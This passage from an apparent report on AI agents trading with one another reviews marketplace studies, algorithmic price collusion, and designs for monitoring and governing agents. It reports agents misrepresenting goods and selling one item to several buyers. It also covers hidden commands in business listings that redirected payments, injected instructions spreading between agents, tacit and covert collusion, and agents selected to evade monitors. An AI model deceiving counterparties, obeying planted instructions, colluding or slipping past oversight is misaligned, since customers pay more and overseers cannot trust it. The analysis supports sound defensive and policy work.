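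Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, while the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

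The employees didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. So a company whose agent regularly overpays might not find out from the employees who use it.

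The participants were colleagues, and all the agents came from one developer, so the experiment had less conflict than a real market between strangers would have.

### Simulated markets with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' assistant agents deal with agents that represent businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, all invented. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. It had to ask about prices and amenities because it didn't know them at the start.

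Bansal and colleagues measured the customer's gain from a purchase as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. For a meal with an average price of $20, V is $40. A customer who pays $18 for the right meal gains $22, but one who pays $18 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating loses $18.

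When the search tool gave each assistant the three businesses that best suited its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. All the models did worse with ordinary keyword search, but the better commercial models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities.

Lengthening the list of search results from 3 businesses to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results led assistants to talk to unsuitable businesses, and that these conversations filled their contexts and produced poor early offers.

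The assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the rate for the third was often close to zero. Bansal and colleagues warn that this would lead businesses to compete on reply speed instead of improving their prices or quality. However, a related test of search position used three identical businesses. If the proposals were also identical, the customer lost nothing when an assistant accepted the first one, and the assistants might have waited if they had reason to expect a better offer.

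Stronger models resisted manipulation better. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to the dishonest business.

The near-perfect results with ideal search don't hold in every kind of market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic experiments with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices. Markets of language-model agents were slower than human markets to approach the price at which supply meets demand, or never reached it, so they allocated goods less efficiently.

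### Promising one item to two buyers

The assistants in Magentic Marketplace didn't build up a history with the businesses they met. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added such a history in *BazaarBench*, which simulates a second-hand market where 100 agents buy, sell and rate one another for 30 days. They built three of these markets, each running on a different model. They then copied each market's final state, gave 20 of its agents a model to test and ran the copy for another seven days. Testing five models with three kinds of instruction in each market took 45 runs.

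The simulation records who owns each item and what condition it is in, so it can detect sales that look successful but aren't. In the three original markets, 32% to 54% of all agreed transactions went through despite at least one safety failure, even though agents were instructed to be truthful and to list only items they owned. The failures ranged from making false claims about an item to sharing personal details.

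One common failure was promising the same item to several buyers. All five tested models did this under ordinary instructions. Each conversation could look reasonable on its own, and the platform didn't reserve an item when the seller accepted an offer. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, without telling agents to break any rules, such attempts rose from 71 to 107. The battery searcher may face the same problem if it buys exclusive rights to a dataset, because it can't see whether the sales agent has promised those rights to another company.

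The third kind of instruction told the tested agents to exploit other traders. The table shows the share of agreed sales that both sides confirmed as complete even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
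| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little between the kinds of instruction, but they weren't equally safe. GPT-5.4-mini tried to list items it didn't own 22 times under each kind, while GPT-5.5 went from 8 attempts to 2. Even GPT-5.5 kept promising one item to several buyers.

Cheating raised the tested agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that a buyer who inspected an item would notice any problem and refuse to pay. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others, so inspection removed almost all the profit from cheating. Inspection works better for a camera than for a dataset, because a buyer who has read all the data no longer needs to pay for it. The battery searcher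 could ask for a sample, but a dishonest seller would choose a good one.

### Using up a shared resource

Agents can also harm one another without negotiating. Suppose five agents, each from a different company, draw on a stock of 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles by the next round, up to 100. If each takes 10 per round, the remaining 50 always grows back to 100. If one agent takes 15 instead, it gains 5 units, but the next stock is 10 units smaller, a loss of 2 for each agent if they share it equally. That agent has a net gain of 3, while the other four lose 2 each. If all five follow this reasoning far enough to take 20 each, nothing is left to grow back.

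GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, tested 15 language models on shared-resource problems involving fishing, grazing and pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Earlier research found that when one agent starts taking too much, others may respond by taking more. The models tested in GovSim are old, but in an informal 2026 test, five copies of GPT-5.6 overused their shared supply of tokens, which hints that the problem remains.

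Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint doesn't work because companies whose agents hold back lose out to those whose agents don't. Agents may also overlook sustainability unless someone includes it in their instructions. A shared limit, such as a quota enforced by the platform, removes the advantage of taking more.

### Many companies, one model

Separately owned agents may act alike because they run on the same model. Suppose ten battery manufacturers use the same model to manage purchases, and news suggests that lithium may become scarce. All ten agents decide to buy three months' supply that afternoon. One order would be a sensible precaution, but the ten orders together create the shortage they were meant to guard against. The companies never communicated, and none can see that the others' agents run on the same model.

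BazaarBench offers some evidence that each model has its own typical failures. In the market that ran on GPT-5.5, the most common completed failure was promising the same item to several buyers (141 cases). With DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was closing a deal too early (321 cases), and with GPT-5.4-mini it was mishandling private information or moving a deal off the platform (76 cases). But each market also had its own goods and personas, and Wang and colleagues ran each only once, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

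Similarity can also help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other. An agent that knows the other is nearly identical can expect it to make the same choice, and so has a reason to cooperate. Such cooperation would help five agents preserve a common resource, but it could also help two sellers keep their prices high.

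### Instructions that spread between agents

A malicious message can spread from one company's agents to another's if it includes an instruction to forward it. An agent that reads the message on a public website may repeat it in a report, and another agent may then trust it because it came from an agent on the same team. Each company sees only a minor anomaly, such as an unexpected request to an outside service, and can't trace the message back through the other companies.

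People or agents have planted such messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to insert instructions for other agents. These were attempts, not successes, and at least 60 came from one account. A separate security flaw let outsiders alter existing posts, so a post that was harmless when someone checked it could become dangerous later.

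A model that resists manipulation by one business may still be vulnerable in a network. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious commands in Magentic Marketplace. It also reports that single malicious messages spread through larger networks of agents, even when the agents ran on models as strong as GPT-5. The comparison isn't exact because the models differed. Still, a message has more chances to get through in a network, and it can spread if just one agent passes it on.

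### Open, tacit and hidden collusion

People would usually want the agents in the failures above to cooperate better, but in a competitive market, customers benefit when sellers don't cooperate. Suppose two suppliers sell equivalent battery data. Their sales agents could collude in three ways.

In open collusion, the agents discuss a plan, for example by agreeing never to charge less than $3,000. This leaves messages that an investigator can read.

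Two pricing agents can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages. Each sees that the other matches every price cut and follows many price rises, so it stops cutting. Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover this conduct by AI systems, although a marketplace can forbid it in its own rules.

Hidden collusion uses messages or actions that look innocent, such as a particular choice of words or the timing of a bid. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues in which one model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do this. The success rate rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the observer lacked. The researchers told the models to pass the secret, so the study shows that models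 could communicate secretly but not that sales agents would do so without being told to.

### Why a high price can last without an agreement

Suppose each of the two suppliers earns 5 per period while both charge the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 10 in that period. The other then cuts its price too, and both earn nothing from then on.

Let δ, the discount factor, be what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth now. Keeping the high price is worth

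5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth 10. The high price therefore lasts if 5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 0.5. A supplier that values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's has no reason to undercut.

Frequent repricing makes this condition much easier to meet. Suppose the suppliers value profit a year from now at 40% of profit today, because new competitors may soon enter the market. If they set prices once a year, δ is 0.4. The high price is then worth 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3, so undercutting pays. If their agents reset prices every day, δ is 0.4^(1/365), or about 0.997. Undercutting then brings one day of extra profit before the competitor responds, and costs the supplier its profit on every later day.

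The condition becomes stricter with more sellers. If n sellers share the same total profit of 10, δ has to be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten sellers. Daily repricing still meets that condition, but ten agents instead of two have to notice and punish a price cut. The calculation shows only that a high price can last once the sellers have reached it. The low price can last as well, because if each seller expects the others to charge it forever, none gains by raising its own price alone.

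### Evidence from pricing software

Simple programs can learn to keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Calvano and colleagues (2020) of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. In a simulated market where sellers repeatedly set prices, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded with a cut, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The punishment was temporary, unlike in the calculation above, but it made undercutting unprofitable.

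The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017. Assad and colleagues compared the stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price, before and after adoption. Hammond and colleagues, citing the 2020 working paper, report that margins rose 28% in areas with two stations and 9% across all areas with competition. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% in areas with two or three stations.

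The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the pattern is harder to explain without weaker competition. Assad and colleagues found no margin gain at stations without local competitors, which should also have gained if the software raised margins only by predicting demand better. They had to infer which stations had adopted the software from changes in how the stations set prices. The software was also much simpler than a language-model agent.

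Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested such agents in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt strongly affected how far prices rose, so a company could encourage collusion without intending to. Fish and colleagues identified concern about price wars as one cause, which fits the calculation above, and found similar behaviour in auctions.

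Agents can also collude by sharing out a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each product to supply and ended up dividing the products among themselves. An agent that leaves a product to its competitor faces less competition for its own, even if the two never discuss prices.

### Whether collusion survives outside the laboratory

Collusion is easy in laboratory markets because they often have just two sellers, which use the same model, have the same costs and give future profits the same weight. A real supplier may face dozens of competitors, new firms can enter, and a manager who needs sales this month may tell the agent to cut prices.

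*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) best supports this objection. Two identical, patient agents kept prices high, with a price elevation of 57% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Differences between the agents generally weakened the effect, and agents that valued only immediate profit pushed prices down. But pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen collusion, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed it. A market in which companies use different models may therefore be less prone to collusion, but it isn't guaranteed to be competitive.

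The objection is also weaker where real markets resemble those in the laboratory. Many local markets have only two or three sellers, as the German study shows, and companies that buy from the same few developers may end up with nearly identical agents. None of these pricing studies measured what language-model agents charged real customers, so they can't show that such agents have already raised prices. They suggest, though, that the risk is highest where a few sellers use similar models, change prices often and can see each other's prices immediately.

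Plain-language instructions could reduce the risk of collusion, because language-model agents, unlike Q-learning programs, respond to them. But Reid and colleagues point out that collusion, unlike most other agent failures, usually benefits the company running the agent. If the supplier's sales agent learns to keep prices high, the supplier sees only a rise in profit, and the customers paying the higher prices can't read the agent's prompt or logs.

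## How could cooperation between separately built teams be monitored?

A supplier that profits from its sales agent's collusion has little reason to look for it, so someone outside the company has to. The marketplace where the agents trade is the obvious candidate. Most of the cooperation there will be the kind everybody wants, such as agreeing on a delivery date or on what counts as one battery system, so the marketplace has to pick out the coordination that harms someone else.

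### Telling useful cooperation from collusion

To judge whether cooperation between teams is acceptable, a monitor can check whom it harms, whether those people agreed to it, and whether the marketplace's rules or the law forbid it. The principals' approval is a poor test, because two suppliers may both be happy with an arrangement that overcharges their customers. The monitor can also consider whether the arrangement would last if everyone knew about it. Teams could keep using a shared delivery format, but a secret agreement never to charge less than $3,000 would probably end because customers would complain to the marketplace.

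These criteria don't settle every case. Suppose the battery study needs data for ten countries. One supplier covers five and another covers seven, so they compete in two. Their sales agents offer all ten countries as a package, and to price it they tell each other what they charge. Both suppliers approve, and the company gets everything in one purchase. But the company can no longer choose between sellers in the two countries both suppliers cover, and agents that know each other's prices there could keep those prices high in later sales.

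A monitor that flags every exchange of prices between competitors would block a useful deal, but one that relies on the principals' approval could miss a harmful deal. Checking whether the suppliers still sell data on the two shared countries separately, and whether prices there rise faster than in the other eight, would give better evidence. The price comparison isn't possible until months after the deal.

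Collecting such evidence requires shared technical systems outside the agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call these systems agent infrastructure and compare them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer regardless of how well people learned to drive.

### Linking agents to owners

A monitor first has to know who each agent belongs to. Credentials that a company issues to its own agents don't help if outsiders can't check them. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when someone has a legal claim, as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

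Few agents offered anything like this at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. The developers of only seven published the fixed technical details that let a website recognise the agent. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so their visits looked like a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that a website could confirm where they came from. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclosed by default that they were AI. Some developers may do more than they document.

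According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026. When a cardholder authorises an agent to buy something, the merchant and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent made the purchase. On the open web, by contrast, technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which solved a similar problem by automatically issuing free security certificates to websites, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents. Issuers also have no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been withdrawn.

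*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents that never registered. An investigator puts a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for that text. In tests, distinctive words worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. To trace agents whose owners filter or reword the text they read, the paper proposes canaries that carry the signal in their meaning, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. The method depends on a provider's records, so it will probably not help with an agent that someone runs on their own computer.

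Knowing who owns an agent matters partly because one owner can run many. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. If a marketplace counted each agent as an independent reviewer, one supplier could write itself dozens of good reviews. But an identity shows only who is responsible for an agent, so a supplier with a verified name can still collude.

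### What an agent card declares

The next layer is a description of what each agent can do. In the Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card" that other agents read before they send it work. The battery searcher might learn from a card that the supplier's agent sells battery data by country and accepts requests in a certain format. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed cards.

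The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes wide support for the protocol within a year of its launch. But only six of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index supported it, and all six were platforms for businesses. These figures are compatible because an organisation can back a standard before its products use it, and the index stops at the end of 2025.

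A signature lets the searcher check who published a card and whether anyone has altered it. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, a card without one is only "a suggestion", since an impostor could have supplied it. But a supplier can still sign a false description. The foundation also notes that A2A doesn't describe what an agent does inside its own process, so even if the card is accurate, the sales agent could pass the searcher's question to a third company without the searcher knowing.

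Chan and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could certify some claims, such as which tools an agent can use or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. They give TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, as an example of how this can fail. TRUSTe often did no checking, and a 2009 study by Edelman found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't. Sites with something to hide had the most to gain from the seal. Someone would therefore have to check the agents' auditors too, and certificates would need an expiry date because an agent's behaviour can change.

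### Joining the two sides' logs

When a deal between two companies' agents goes wrong, each company has a record of only what its own agents did. Reid and colleagues propose linking these records through a shared system for identifying agents. Each company would sign its records, and all the records would go into a log that shows whether anyone has changed an entry afterwards.

Such a log would have exposed the earlier misunderstanding over battery sales. The supplier's record would count modules and the company's would count complete systems, so each entry would look correct alone, but an investigator who matched them by transaction number would see the mistake immediately. If each piece of data also carried a tag showing its origin, the investigator could find every report that used the wrong figure, or trace a malicious instruction back to the company where it entered.

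The techniques for signing and protecting records exist, but Reid and colleagues describe the joined log only as something that companies could build under a shared agreement. Many companies would have trouble supplying their half. Of the 30 agents in the index, only 10 gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had reached a limit.

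A signature commits the signer to an account of an event but doesn't prove that the event happened. If the supplier claims to have delivered a file and the company has no record of receiving it, the log shows a dispute but not who is right. Joined logs work best when the two sides have opposing interests, because each has a reason to record what the other leaves out. Two suppliers that both profit from high prices have no such reason, and if both leave out the same message, the joined log shows no gap.

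### Looking for patterns across the market

Collusion may still be visible in how sellers trade. A marketplace operator is well placed to look for it, because it sees every seller's prices and can check for prices that move together, bids that seem to support one another, or sellers that cut supply at the same time. Reid and colleagues call this population-level monitoring. The open web has no such intermediary, and methods for monitoring agents there by combining volunteers' data are at an early stage.

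Monitoring a whole population for collusion can produce many false alarms. Twenty sellers form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If nobody is colluding and a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs, each run will flag about two pairs on average, with an 85% chance of flagging at least one. Weekly tests would produce about 100 false alarms a year.

Now suppose one pair is colluding, and the test detects it 80% of the time. The table shows how the results change as the market grows.

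| Sellers | Pairs | Innocent pairs flagged per test | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 2 | 30% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12 | 6% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 199 | 0.4% |

With 20 sellers, an investigator can check every flagged pair, but with 200, the investigator would have to clear about 250 innocent pairs for each colluding pair found. Searching for groups of three is harder, because 20 sellers form 1,140 such groups.

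A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real collusion. If it wrongly flagged one innocent pair in 10,000, weekly tests of the marketplace with 20 sellers would produce about one false alarm a year. A monitor could also investigate only pairs that the test flags two weeks in a row. That works if false alarms are random, but an innocent pair may have a lasting reason to move together, and the test would then flag it every week.

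### Same model or secret coordination

Agents that run on the same model can act alike without coordinating. If two sales agents both raise their prices by 8% on the same afternoon, they may have coordinated, or they may have responded to the same news in the same way.

Pairs of agents built on the same model family are likely to be common. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If 20 sellers were spread as evenly as possible over these three families, 57 of the 190 pairs would share one. Suppose the test wrongly flags 20% of those pairs and 1% of the rest. Each time it was run, it would wrongly flag about 13 pairs, compared with about two if the rate were 1% for every pair.

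The marketplace could distinguish between the two explanations by changing what the agents see. The table shows what to expect from sellers A and B in each case.

| Change | If they only respond to the same news | If they follow each other's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Hide each seller's prices from the other in randomly chosen weeks | They still move together | They drift apart in those weeks |
| Lower the marketplace's fee for A only | Only A's price changes | B's price changes too |
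| Send the market news to A a day late | A moves a day after B | A moves as soon as it sees B's new price |

The weeks have to be chosen at random, or something else, such as a holiday sale, might explain the difference. Real pairs will probably show a mix of the two patterns, so the marketplace would measure how much the link between the prices weakens.

The test can show that the agents respond to each other's prices, but ordinary competitors do that as well, so the investigator would have to look at how they respond. A competitor usually tries to win customers when its rival raises a price. Agents that regularly follow each other's price rises, punish each cut and then return to the high price look more like a cartel. The test could also clear a pair that harms customers. As the argument from decision theory suggests, two nearly identical agents might each keep the price high because each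 expects the other to make the same choice. Hiding their prices from each other would not change this, so the marketplace also has to compare prices with costs.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this test on language-model agents. Hiding prices in a live market could cost innocent sellers money, so a marketplace might first run copies of the agents in a simulation. Reid and colleagues recommend a related test for single agents, which changes only what the agent is told about monitoring in its instructions. If a sales agent charges more when it is told that nobody is watching, its owner has good reason to investigate.

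### Pausing trade automatically

A careful investigation may take weeks, while agents can change their prices every few seconds. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend circuit breakers, which slow or stop activity automatically when a measure crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash. On a data marketplace, crossing the first threshold might limit how often sellers can change prices, crossing the second might suspend particular agents, and crossing the third might stop all automated trading.

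Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel into a service. A marketplace, for example, could then close that channel while people continued to buy and sell. It could encourage agents to use the channel by allowing them more requests there than on the pages designed for people.

A circuit breaker shows only that a measurement crossed a threshold. If the marketplace suspended every seller flagged by the 1% test, it would stop up to four innocent sellers at a time, so a weak signal should lead to a mild response. Reid and colleagues also want the marketplace to keep some thresholds secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. Secret thresholds make suspensions harder to challenge, even for an innocent supplier that loses a week's sales. The marketplace could keep the threshold secret but show the suspended supplier the evidence and offer a quick appeal.

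A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the sale gives people time to react, which can prevent panics in which thousands of agents act at once. It does much less to prevent collusion. In the earlier calculation with two suppliers, each would have to hold its prices for about nine months before undercutting the other became profitable.

Circuit breakers currently work within one platform. If a false report about lithium spread through several marketplaces, each operator could halt trading only on its own marketplace. Reid and colleagues found no forum in which operators could agree on a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other companies' business by mistake.

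Some deals can be reversed after a pause. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and Chan and colleagues would extend such rollbacks to other actions by agents. But the sale of a dataset can't be fully reversed once the buyer has read the data. Easy reversals could also make owners less careful with their agents, because others would bear part of the loss from a mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest charging owners an insurance premium for the right to reverse a deal.

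### Sharing reports of incidents

One company may discover a problem that others are about to have. If a supplier's agent passes a malicious instruction to the battery searcher, the supplier may never see the result, but the company that runs the searcher can warn everyone else who deals with the supplier. Chan and colleagues would let both people and agents report such incidents, because agents will witness many that no person sees. These reports may be the only source of information about agents that people run on their own computers.

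In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that AI companies paid outsiders to report security flaws and that civil society groups collected reports of other incidents. But companies and governments did not have to respond to these reports, and only people could submit them. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

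Reports can't show how common a problem is, because someone has to notice it and decide to report it. None of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face alerted a person. Companies may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. Aviation has reduced this reluctance with confidential reports, which let the industry learn from mistakes without naming the airline. But confidentiality also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, so a serious collusion case would need a separate route to an investigator.

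False reports are a risk too. A supplier's agent could write a hundred convincing complaints about a competitor in a few minutes. If the marketplace required each report to come from a verified owner, it could count all hundred as one complaint.

### Trade secrets and personal data

All these layers collect information that companies may want to keep private. The company behind the battery study wouldn't want competitors to learn which markets it is considering, and the supplier's logs may contain customers' names. Chan and colleagues add that a leaked record of agents' identities and habits would help attackers choose targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

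Selective disclosure answers part of this objection. A company can use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. For example, its agent could prove that the company can afford a $3,000 purchase without showing its bank balance. Agents can also work with placeholders, so the log contains "customer 17" while separate software stores the customer's name.

This works well for simple facts that someone has already verified. It is harder to use for collusion, because an investigator may not know which fact to ask for. The marketplace can reduce the problem by starting with prices, which it already has, and asking for messages or reasoning only from a pair that repeatedly fails the tests. It must also prevent sellers from seeing what it collects, because a database of every seller's planned prices would be very useful to a cartel.

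### Agents that learn to satisfy the monitor

Reid and colleagues' advice to keep a monitor's scores out of training also applies here. An agent that loses reward for openly discussing prices with a competitor may switch to tacit or hidden collusion, which is harder to detect.

Keeping the scores out of training may not be enough, though, because choosing between finished agents can have a similar effect. Suppose a supplier tries ten sales agents and keeps the one that earns the most without being flagged. It hasn't trained any agent against the monitor, but it may have selected the one best at evading it. The marketplace can make it harder to select for evasion by keeping some of its tests secret and changing them regularly. It can also rely more on outcomes, such as the prices customers are charged, because an agent that can easily disguise its messages still can't hide the high prices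 it charges.

### Agents outside the scheme

Any voluntary scheme will miss some agents, and it will cover a smaller share of pairs than of agents. If 12 of the 20 sellers (60%) share their logs, both logs are available for only 66 of the 190 pairs (35%). The sellers that don't share may also be the ones with the most to hide.

A marketplace can require every seller to join, and it already sees everyone's prices. Deals made elsewhere are harder to monitor. Companies can report what unregistered agents do to them and tell their own agents to refuse large deals with unidentified agents, which gives honest suppliers a reason to register. These measures discourage suppliers from staying unregistered, but two suppliers could still coordinate through a private channel that no member sees, and only someone with the legal power to demand their records could inspect it.

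### Using rewards instead of watching every action

A different approach gives agents a reason to behave well, so that nobody has to watch everything they do. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models this with the economics of employment contracts. A designer hires n identical agents but can't see how much effort each one makes. It sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort:

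y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise

The variance of the noise is G(n)σ², where σ² reflects how uncertain the measurement is and G(n) grows faster and faster as the team gets larger. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b for every unit of y. Effort costs an agent ½ce², and agents dislike unpredictable pay to a degree r. For a team of a given size, the best reward is

b = q / (1 + r·c·G(n)·σ²)

where q is the price of a unit of output. A noisier measure makes pay more of a gamble, so the designer has to offer weaker rewards.

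Ray's main result is that when noise increases, the designer should mainly shrink the team. Suppose q is $1, G(n) is n², and r·c·σ² is 0.01. The best team has ten agents and the best reward is $0.50. If σ² then quadruples and the team stays at ten, the best reward falls to $0.20. If the designer instead cuts the team to five, the best reward is $0.50 again, and profit is 25% higher than with ten agents. The reward stays exactly the same only if G(n) is a constant times a power of n, such as n². For the other forms of G(n) that Ray considers, the reward still changes less than it would with a fixed team.

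Ray then adds a supervisor, which could itself be an AI agent, that can spend resources to make the measure more accurate. The supervisor's reward also depends on y, so it has a reason to reduce the noise. Better supervisors make larger teams worthwhile, and the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. In the model, when measurement becomes harder, the designer gives the supervisor a weaker reward, because the designer has already cut the team and a smaller team needs less supervision.

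The result supports limiting the size of a team that is hard to monitor, but its assumptions exclude most of the problems that arise between separately owned agents. Ray assumes that one designer sets every agent's rewards and chooses the size of the team, and that the agents don't collude with one another or with the supervisor. Ray also assumes that the agents respond to rewards and are risk-averse, arguing that an agent with a very low payoff might run out of budget and shut down. But a language-model agent may just follow its instructions while its owner keeps the money. Ray tested the model with simulations based on its own equations, not with real agents.

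Other financial arrangements don't need a common designer. Chan and colleagues discuss commitment devices, which make a promise costly or impossible to break. The company could pay $3,000 into escrow, where a third party holds it until the data passes an agreed check. Five companies could each promise to limit their use of a shared resource if the other four do the same. But these devices could also enforce a promise between agents to keep prices high, so the marketplace would have to restrict which promises it supports.

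Letting the marketplace be the monitor also creates a conflict of interest. Ray's supervisor earns more when the team produces more, which suits a designer who wants more output. But a marketplace that takes 10% of each sale earns $300 when a dataset costs $3,000 and $200 when it costs $2,000, so it profits from the collusion it is supposed to find unless high prices drive away enough buyers. A separate monitor with a fixed fee wouldn't have that conflict, but it would have little reason to search hard. Its client could tie part of the fee to how many planted cases of collusion it finds and deduct something for each innocent pair it accuses.

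## Who could make and enforce rules for agents with many owners?

A marketplace that catches two suppliers' sales agents keeping prices high needs a rule against it and a way to make the suppliers stop. If the agents trade elsewhere, someone else has to provide the rule and enforce it. That could be the companies that sign a contract, the platform where the agents meet, standards bodies, states, or groups of users who govern a shared resource together. These differ most in whom they can bind without consent.

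### Five kinds of rule-maker

The company behind the battery study can start with its contracts. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), advises companies that buy agents to require audits, keep a right to human oversight and settle in advance who pays for what an agent does. The company could put similar terms in its contract for the supplier's data. If the other side breaks them, the company can sue or end the contract. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent told to buy ten chairs at $100 each that instead buys one chair 1,000 times. The bill is $100,000 instead of $1,000, and the customer may claim gross negligence to avoid a cap on damages.

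A contract mainly protects the people who had a say in it. Two suppliers have no reason to write one that protects their customers from them, and a stronger party can use a contract to shift risk onto a weaker one. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest builders of agents has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

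A platform can impose the same rules on every owner that wants to trade there. Standards bodies can't force anyone to comply, but a buyer, a platform or a law can require compliance with their standards. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary published on Mondaq, predicts that voluntary US guidance on agents will become a de facto standard in this way. A state can impose rules on people who would never agree to them, and can demand the records of two suppliers that use a private channel. A community of users, such as farmers who share an irrigation canal, can make rules for its members and exclude those who break them.

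| Rule-maker | Whom it binds | What it can require | How it enforces | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting parties | Those who sign | Almost anything lawful, such as audits, logs and compensation | Claims for breach, ending the contract | Anyone who has not signed |
| Platform | Every owner that trades there | Registration, deposits, limits on requests | Forfeited deposits, suspension, removal | Owners that deal elsewhere |
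| Standards body | Nobody directly | Nothing by itself, though it can define formats, credentials and good practice | Through buyers, platforms or laws that demand compliance | Anyone who can do business without complying |
| State | Everyone in its jurisdiction | Disclosure, safety measures, compensation | Courts, fines, prosecution, powers to demand records | Owners it can't identify, and many owners abroad |
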